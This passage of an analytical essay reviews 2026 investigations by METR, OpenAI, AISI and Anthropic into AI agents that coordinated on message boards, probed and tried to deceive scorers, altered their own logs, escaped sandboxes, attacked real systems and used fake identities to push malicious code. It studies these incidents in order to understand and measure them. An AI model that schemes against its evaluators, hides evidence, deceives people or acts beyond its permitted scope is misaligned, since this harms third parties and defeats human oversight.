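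One project is especially hard to explain as trial and error within a run. Submitting an answer ended a run, so no agent could watch the scorer and then use what it learned. An agent suggested that others, just before submitting, leave behind a small program that would report to the board when the scorer ran. The first reports revealed little, and the project faded. The coordinator revived it by appointing agents to recruit volunteers who had little budget left. On 11 July, after about a dozen agents had offered help, one volunteer's program sent back the beginning of the command that starts the scorer. The agents on the board collectively improved the method by trial and error, but each volunteer's run ended before it could see what its own program reported.

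Volunteers in these experiments could also lose their own tasks. In a related project, agents tried to shut down their own target programs, hoping that an easier version would load. One agent agreed but asked for two more hours, and another pressed it, arguing that the result would save hundreds. The first agent then wrote that its "gut says don't throw away" the remaining budget, but that "continuity and fairness says go". METR thinks it probably went through with the experiment but did not confirm this.

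Most volunteers had little to lose, although such passages read like accounts of heroism. Many believed they had already disqualified themselves, and others were almost out of budget. If an agent puts its own chance of passing at 1 percent and thinks the experiment could help 200 others, it needs to care about them only slightly for volunteering to make sense. The agent that had proposed the reporting programs withdrew when its turn came, because it estimated that a more ambitious version carried a risk of more than 10 percent to its own task and judged the likely benefit too small. This difference would be expected if the agents were following a plan that weighed risks against benefits, but not if they had a fixed habit of helping.

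Habit may still explain why the agents gave any weight to the others' success. One volunteer reasoned, "We should obey collective." In OpenAI's training with the official tool, agents benefited from working together, and they may have carried that habit over to unfamiliar agents with separate tasks.

The agents that joined the attack itself show fewer signs of planning. METR had AI models tag the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 mentioned information about the scorer or access to it, 89 mentioned solutions or other agents' logs, 44 were exploring opportunistically, and 21 wanted to help the others. But METR found that many had no clear idea how the attack would help. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra says that many agents joined simply because the attack was a project on the board and might be useful. Patel compares them to people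 who join a riot, and Cotra partly agrees.

The two reports also differ on what the attack was for. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to steal solutions, while METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. METR's reading fits the sequence of events better, because the agents already had a way to produce the right answer to any task.

### Days of work to get past a check that did not exist

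Within an hour of the board's first message, an agent proposed a way to calculate the flag for any task without attacking anything. Within about four hours, another agent had extracted its real flag and confirmed that it matched the calculated one. Submitting the calculated flag would have earned a pass. But the agents' instructions warned that any approach other than using the named weakness would fail. The agents had also read the published paper on ExploitGym, and believed that the scorer would check their logs as well as the flag and fail them if they had not used that weakness. OpenAI had not implemented the log check, but the agents spent the next few days trying to get past it.

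Trial and error needs feedback, and no agent could submit a disguised answer, see that it had failed, and try again. But the agents could see whether a modified program ran or a server responded, which is enough to explain how they built their tools, though not why they built those tools in particular. The real scorer can't explain that choice either, because it would have passed the agents on the first day.

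The agents warned newcomers not to look at the calculated flag. An agent that was just doing whatever produced a pass would have no reason to give this warning, but one that expected a checker to search its log for the first place where the flag appears would. Agents that had already seen the flag called themselves "poisoned" and looked for ways to remove the evidence. A belief they had taken from a paper therefore guided their actions, as the definition of a plan requires.

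Even this planning shows signs of habit. The agents tried to disguise their recorded actions but not their chains of thought, although a scorer with the whole log could have read both, and a careful planner would have worried about that. METR suggests that OpenAI's practice of not training on chains of thought may have taught the model that scorers ignore them, though the agents may also have got the idea from the paper. The agents seem to have planned in detail around the risks that training had taught them to notice, but training had not taught them to notice the obvious risk that a scorer would read their chains of thought, and they seem to have overlooked it.

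A developer with the original model could have tested this by stating in the task description that only the flag counted. An agent following the plan described here would then submit the calculated flag at once, while an agent with a habit of disguising its work would keep doing so.

The agents aimed their concealment almost entirely at software. METR found that they often reasoned about getting past the scorer and automated security checks, but only rarely and weakly about deceiving people. In the clearest cases of concealment, agents labelled malicious changes to Hugging Face's files as routine tests. This meets the definition of scheming used here, but the agents' goal was to pass a test, and neither report found evidence of a larger goal.

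### How METR read 1,300 logs

Many of the logs contained millions of tokens. If each had only one million, a person reading at normal speed would need about 50 hours per log, or more than 30 years of full-time work for all of them. METR had six days and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. It spent about $400,000 worth of credits provided by OpenAI.

The findings depended as much on which logs were chosen as on how they were read. METR's first set grew to about 285 logs, most of which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check for missing logs, METR tried to trace random messages from the board to the logs of the agents that wrote them. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, which showed that the set contained only about 30 percent of the relevant activity.

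OpenAI then searched for every agent that had interacted with the board and supplied 1,196 logs, some of which were already in the first set. This time METR traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that wrote them and another six to a likely author. It concludes that the final set covers a little over 90 percent of the activity on the board.

After the second visit, METR was still very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. Cotra says in Patel's interview that the agents' names, vetoes and orders to hold could have been "some sort of weird play-acting". Once the investigators had nearly all the logs, they could follow a project from the first suggestion through the agents that worked on it to its result, and they saw that much of the coordination was real. In this case, reading only the most suspicious logs had made the agents look less organised than they were.

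Much of METR's limitations section is about its AI readers. One missed a large amount of data while drawing an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of logs. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they read about. One described an agent's malicious change to a Hugging Face file without making clear that the agent had disguised it. A second reader, asked to review the case, replied that the first might have overstated the problem because the agent had approval from the board. METR warns that the anecdotes its readers chose may make the agents seem more honest, or more impressive and better coordinated, than they were.

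GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis but is not confident that METR would have noticed a lie.

These errors matter more for rare than for common behaviour. An AI classifier produced the figure of about 700 attackers among the 1,300 logs. If it missed a tenth of the real attackers and wrongly flagged a tenth of the other agents, the true number would be about 710, so the conclusion would hardly change. But the search for agents that considered telling a human returned only ten cases, and four to seven of those were false alarms.

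The same search could also have missed real cases. Another of METR's searches found 96 logs in which agents had made the record differ from what they did, usually as a small test, but it missed the board's founder, which had done the same. Even if the search for agents that considered telling a human found only a quarter of them, the true number would be at most about 24, or 2 percent, so it is fairly safe to conclude that few did.

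The results also depend on definitions. METR reports that at least 20 percent of the agents showed a clear interest in altering their own records, but earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50 percent.

Some findings hardly depend on the AI readers' judgement. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, 19 agents began to sign their messages cryptographically, and software can verify the signatures behind METR's count of 429 signed messages. But METR's account of why the 100 agents joined in the busiest hour relies entirely on AI summaries that it had no time to inspect closely. OpenAI further narrowed the selection of agents' thoughts that METR could quote, allowing it to publish word for word only 30 of the more than 100 excerpts it had provided.

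### Civilizations, pathfinding and poor scoring

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes the events as the rise and fall of three secret AI "civilizations". The first used the boards of May and June, the second attacked Hugging Face, and the third broke into OpenAI's own systems by 19 July. When readers objected that programs have no desires, he replied that the behaviour is "impossible to make sense of" without words like intention and motivation, and that the danger is the same whatever people call it.

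Patel's language works well for the coordinator and the reporting programs. An observer who assumes that the coordinator wanted to fool the scorer can predict which projects it will support and when it will abandon them, which is Dennett's test for taking the intentional stance. It works less well for the group. Patel uses the Mafia's code of silence as a comparison for the agents' failure to alert anyone, but people who keep such a code know they could talk and choose not to. Almost none of these agents considered telling a human. One of the few that considered it wrote that there was no user to notify, although agents on the board had internet access by then and another agent had thought of sending an email.

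The agents' scruples were uneven. One agent wanted to email a dataset's owner to ask for access, using an account it had found on a server the agents had broken into. It asked the board for permission, and another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering. An agent interested only in results would have sent the email, and one that weighed right and wrong consistently would have objected to the break-ins too. The veto looks more like a learned aversion to a familiar kind of misconduct.

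In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) writes that the events match old predictions so closely that readers would have dismissed them as fiction for being "too on the nose". The match counts in favour of the people who made those predictions, but it also raises the possibility that the agents were imitating such stories. Imitation could explain some of the wording, such as talk of a collective, but imitation alone would not have given the agents working credentials or information about the scorer.

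Salvaggio describes the agents as one model run 1,200 times, which explains why so many made the same choice. METR thinks it may also explain how they could understand terse messages that seem to lack the necessary context. It is a good reason not to treat 700 attackers as 700 separate judgements. But the copies acted differently depending on their budgets, what they had seen and the messages they received, and together they learned things about the scorer that no isolated copy could have. "Pathfinding" describes how they tried one opening after another, but it does not account for the days they spent preparing for a check they had only read about.

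Dooms's explanation is that the agents found by trial and error that undesirable actions raised their scores. This fits the training runs of May and June, in which agents did earn rewards for going out of bounds. In the July test, the agents received no scores while they worked, so her explanation applies only if they were acting on habits they already had. Those habits can explain the probing and the readiness to collaborate, but they explain less well why agents avoided looking at the right answer.

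OpenAI's own report strongly supports Khlaaf's call for engineering discipline. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. When OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, the leaders in charge of incident response had not understood what the board meant. Isolating the agents properly would have prevented the attack whatever went on inside the model, so this argument can't settle whether the agents planned.

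Part of the dispute is about consciousness. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Being You* (2021) that intelligence and consciousness are separate and that one can exist without the other. If he is right, the volunteers' talk of sacrifice may reflect how they chose even if they felt nothing.

Cotra and Greenblatt's report combines explanations that people tend to treat as rivals in public debate. It describes agents that reasoned about goals, divided up work and changed course, and suggests that some of their dispositions came from training. Before the report came out, Greenblatt made a related argument to Patel, that AI systems' drive to cheat for reward might cause people to lose control of them. The combined explanation covers more of the evidence than any of the others, but it leaves open where the planning came from. OpenAI's agreement with the investigators excluded the questions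 of how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model, accounted for 122 of the 1,196 logs in the final set, so the behaviour was not confined to the research model, which was specially trained to persist. OpenAI did not publish how many of the original runs used each model. If a tenth of them used GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models were about equally likely to end up on the board, and the special training made little difference. If half of them used GPT-5.6 Sol, the research model was about nine times as likely to end up there.

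## Three further incidents of 2026 and their run counts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, also had an incident in July 2026. Unlike OpenAI, it published how many runs used each of the two models involved.

### Ten runs out of 122

AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which agents had to break into a simulated network and find protected data. AISI gave them internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these across nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run.

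AISI discovered the problem on 28 July, when its security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving a test machine. It then reviewed all 122 runs, using automated scans and expert reading. The rates below are therefore based on every run, not just the ones someone happened to notice, although the reviewers may have missed some actions.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an out-of-scope action | Share | 95 percent interval |
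|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10 to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1 to 15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 to 7% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4 to 15% |

AISI stresses that the 19 actions were not separate incidents and that most came from one agent's sustained effort. Dividing the 19 actions by the 122 runs would give 16 percent, about twice the share of runs that went wrong.

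If the ten runs had fallen at random among the 122, the chance that at least nine would be Mythos 5's is about 1 in 3,000. Any of the seven models could have stood out, so the corrected chance is seven times higher, or about 1 in 400. It is therefore unlikely that the open internet connection and missing filters affected every model equally. A one-in-10,000 accident would also be very unlikely to happen in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs.

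Both conclusions assume the runs were independent, but some were not. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used. If six of the nine Mythos 5 runs had only followed an earlier agent, there would be three independent cases for Mythos 5 and one for GPT-5.6 Sol. The chance of at least that much concentration would then be about 1 in 8, even before correcting for the number of models.

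The concentration doesn't show that the other five models would behave better, either. If they shared the 44 runs equally, each had about nine, and a model with Mythos 5's rate would have a 12 percent chance of completing nine runs without an incident. A less capable model might also avoid incidents only because it gets stuck earlier.

In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Stokel-Walker reports two readings of the incident. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, says, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Willison also finds the attacks unsurprising, given the open connection and disabled filters. But AISI asked for hacking in all 122 runs and found no such attacks in 112 of them. Mitchell's warning that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions that made the incident possible is better supported. Marius Hobbhahn,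 who runs the scheming research company Apollo Research, argues that similar behaviour at several developers suggests a persistent problem rather than a quirk of one company's training. AISI's figures offer limited support for this, since only one of the 35 runs with OpenAI's model went beyond the test.

### Evidence of deception in the most serious run

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 found a public software project, which it seems to have mistaken for part of the exercise, and tried to get harmful code accepted into it. It used several invented identities to pressure the project's maintainers. When someone warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and used a second account to vouch for the code. According to a summary of its reasoning, which Willison reproduces from AISI's technical report, the agent delayed the second account's comment so that it "reads as independent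 feedback rather than coordinated". The agent also edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. A maintainer rejected the code.

This is strong evidence of a plan to mislead whoever was reading. The agent gave its reason before acting, and the delay is useful only if a reader compares the times of the two comments. An agent repeating a habit of posting supportive comments would have no reason to wait. However, the agent probably formed the plan during a long search. AISI describes an agent that kept looking for ways to complete a difficult task and found that some of them involved deceiving people.

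It is unclear from the log whom the agent thought it was deceiving. AISI says the evidence is mixed on when the agent understood that its actions had real effects and how far it believed it was in a fictional test. An agent that thinks it is fooling fictional characters in a hacking exercise may write the same sentences as one that knows it is fooling real strangers. Rerunning Mythos 5 from just before the second account's comment, with an added statement that the maintainer is a real person unconnected with the test, would help distinguish these two cases.

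The exercise may also have pushed agents towards such routes. An error in some prompts led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed, and nobody had told them not to deceive people. But AISI found the same behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended, so the faulty prompts cannot fully explain it. Comparing how often the behaviour occurred with correct and faulty prompts would show how much the error contributed.

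### How Anthropic came to call its models reckless

Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs, because four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company. One outside supplier built all the exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the worst case, Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public software library. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used a password that leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

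Seven runs among the 481 million logs that Anthropic searched would be a rate of 1 in 69 million, and the six found in the earlier search of about 141,000 would be 1 in 24,000. Neither rate measures how likely the models are to act this way when they can, because most of those runs gave them no opportunity. Measuring that would require dividing by the number of runs in which a model could reach outside systems and could not finish its task by the intended route. In reruns from such a point, Opus 4.7 engaged with the real company more than two-thirds of the time, so behavior that is very rare in a company's records can still be a model's usual response to a particular situation.

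In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models had mistaken real targets for simulated ones. In September, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation and acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. It now attributes the attacks to recklessness, meaning a willingness to cause harm while narrowly pursuing a task, and to biased reasoning about whether the environment was real.

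The July explanation implies that Mythos 5 sincerely misjudged the evidence. To check this, Anthropic showed each result from the run separately to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79 percent of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly read the evidence that way in about 1 percent of its actions. It could therefore recognize the signs of a real system, but what had already happened in the run had biased its judgement.

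Anthropic also paused the log at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to publish the software, the model said they might in about 88 percent of its answers. That figure fell to about 15 percent by action 250 and was near zero by the time the model published the software, around action 1,400. It jumped back to about 40 percent after the software that manages long runs condensed the history a second time. The model's stated certainty therefore depended partly on how its history was presented to it.

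If the belief in a simulation had been driving the attack, weakening that belief should have reduced the attack. In the earlier reruns, stronger evidence against it changed what Mythos 5 said far more than what it did. When the model admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic also asked it why it was continuing. The model withdrew the admission in 56 percent of cases and stopped or narrowed its actions in only 7 percent. These results are the main support for the word "reckless", because the model could recognize the risk and usually continued anyway.

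The early version of Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, tried to end its task after accidentally making its own target unreachable, but a fault in Anthropic's software blocked the command. It tried seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into an outsider's machine. An agent set on attacking outsiders would probably not have kept trying to quit. But it still wasn't careful, since its reasoning never questioned whether it had permission.

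Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide evidence of their actions, coordinate with other agents or pursue goals beyond the exercise, but its tests leave more doubt about whether Mythos 5's statements were frank. When told that its operators would not read an answer, the model acknowledged possible harm in 27 percent of cases, compared with 13 percent otherwise. At 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning called its surroundings simulated, Anthropic's tool for translating activations into text showed signs that they were real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool can invent details.

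Habit may explain part of the bias, because many of Anthropic's training tasks use imitation websites and a model that concludes it is in a simulation is usually right. In about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's training runs, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by reasoning that it was in a simulation. This became rarer as training went on, which suggests that rewards were not strengthening it. Anthropic found no single cause, but a version of the model trained on more tasks that reward stopping at a legitimate obstacle averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released version.

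Anthropic then built a simulated version of the hacking exercises. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 percent. In every harmful run, the model had written that at least part of its surroundings was fake, and this time it was correct. The test therefore can't show whether the models act because they believe nobody will be hurt, or adopt that belief so that they can continue. An automated tester was also trying to draw out bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed exercise would produce.

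### Posts from an unknown number of runs

Outside researchers had much less information when they found a message board on a little-used German wiki for programmers. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, by Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd and others, describes about 18,000 posts by AI agents, nearly all made between 24 May and 22 June 2026. The agents had timed tasks that required looking up facts online. They were supposed to have read-only internet access, but they used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions.

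The researchers had the agents' posts but not their chains of thought or the number of runs. Their conclusion that the agents worked together still holds, because the agents collaborated through the posts. On 20 June, for example, one agent posted a way around a network restriction, and 14 minutes later another reported that it had worked. The evidence that the agents were OpenAI's is indirect but consistent. The agents' own statements prove little, since a model can be wrong about who made it. But *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* (ICTbusiness) reports that about 98.5 percent of nearly 17,000 edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI often uses. Internet addresses linked to OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June, and the agents abruptly stopped the next day. The researchers infer that OpenAI had noticed and intervened.

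Some posts are evidence that an agent acted on purpose. The wiki's administrator was deleting the agents' pages in alphabetical order, and one agent made a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ" so that it would last longer. Such a name is useful only to someone who expects the deletions to continue in that order, so chance is a poor explanation for the choice. However, one such page among 18,000 posts is little evidence about how the typical agent behaves.

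Other posts are harder to interpret without the reasoning behind them. In a passage that Techdirt quotes, the researchers report that agents posed as the site's administrator "for unknown reasons". They were right to leave the reason open, because the agents may have wanted to protect their pages from deletion, copied a name already in use on the site, or tested what the site would accept. The researchers also could not tell whether the tasks belonged to a test or to training, where successful cheating could have become a habit.

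No rate can be calculated from the posts. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 3,700 distinct names that the agents chose for themselves, but one agent may use several names, and copies of a model often choose the same one. Even if the names belonged to 3,700 different agents, that would be more than a third of 10,000 runs but only about one in 2,700 of 10 million. Outsiders also cannot count the agents that read the wiki without posting or never found it.

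The sharp rise in activity on 16 June also has two possible explanations. Many more agents may have become inclined to cheat, or one group's posts may have drawn in the rest. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that show how strong the second effect can be. When agents could see that the scorer had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94 percent of them cheated. When these agents were given a new problem with no shared record to copy from, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of agents that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. A few agents acting first could therefore lead to thousands of posts.

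The number of posts is also a minimum. According to Reuters, Von Arx and Byrd had been searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how volunteers began finding other sites after the two published. By 9 September, the list had grown by 12.

OpenAI said little in the first days after the discovery. It had acknowledged that its agents also targeted other sites, though less seriously, but had released details only of the attack on Hugging Face. It did not immediately answer questions from Fortune (2026). Techzine's *OpenAI agents turned a German wiki into a secret message board* reports that, according to Reuters' sources, OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks. Neither OpenAI's August report nor METR's explicitly mentions the wiki. OpenAI could settle the most important open questions by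 publishing how many runs there were and whether they were part of training.

### Cheating rates over 25 fixed scenarios

A test with a fixed set of tasks avoids the problem of a missing denominator. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often agents cheat on ordinary work. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. The lowest rate is 0.8 percent, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and the highest is 62.8 percent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

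Every model faces the same situations, so a gap this large can't come from heavier use, closer press attention or more diligent users. Some models cheat far more than others in these scenarios. Small gaps are weaker evidence of a difference between models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 percent, with an interval from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, about what 140 independent runs would give. Gemini 4 Neon, at 8.0 percent, may not be worse.

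These averages can also hide clustering. A model could score 4 percent by cheating in every run of only one scenario, or by cheating in one of every 25 runs of each scenario. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, which helps readers tell these patterns apart.

It is less clear how far the rates apply elsewhere. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) relays the argument that minor cheating warns of problems in more serious settings. Anthropic's experiments partly support this. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat carried out a simplified, simulated attack on Hugging Face in 38 percent of runs, while none of eight ordinary Claude models did so. But Mythos 5.1, which caused severe harm in a third of the simulated hacking exercises, never tried to leave its sandbox in a separate set of coding tasks.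 A model's low rate in one setting is therefore weak evidence about its rate in another.

Even a precise rate does not show an agent's motive, because Gray Swan counts what agents do. Its definition of cheating covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. It may have overlooked the other team, training may have rewarded it for clearing space quickly, or it may have known that the file was in use and decided to say nothing. All three cases would count equally toward the rate. To distinguish them, a tester could clearly mark the file as in use and vary whether anyone will check the store afterwards.
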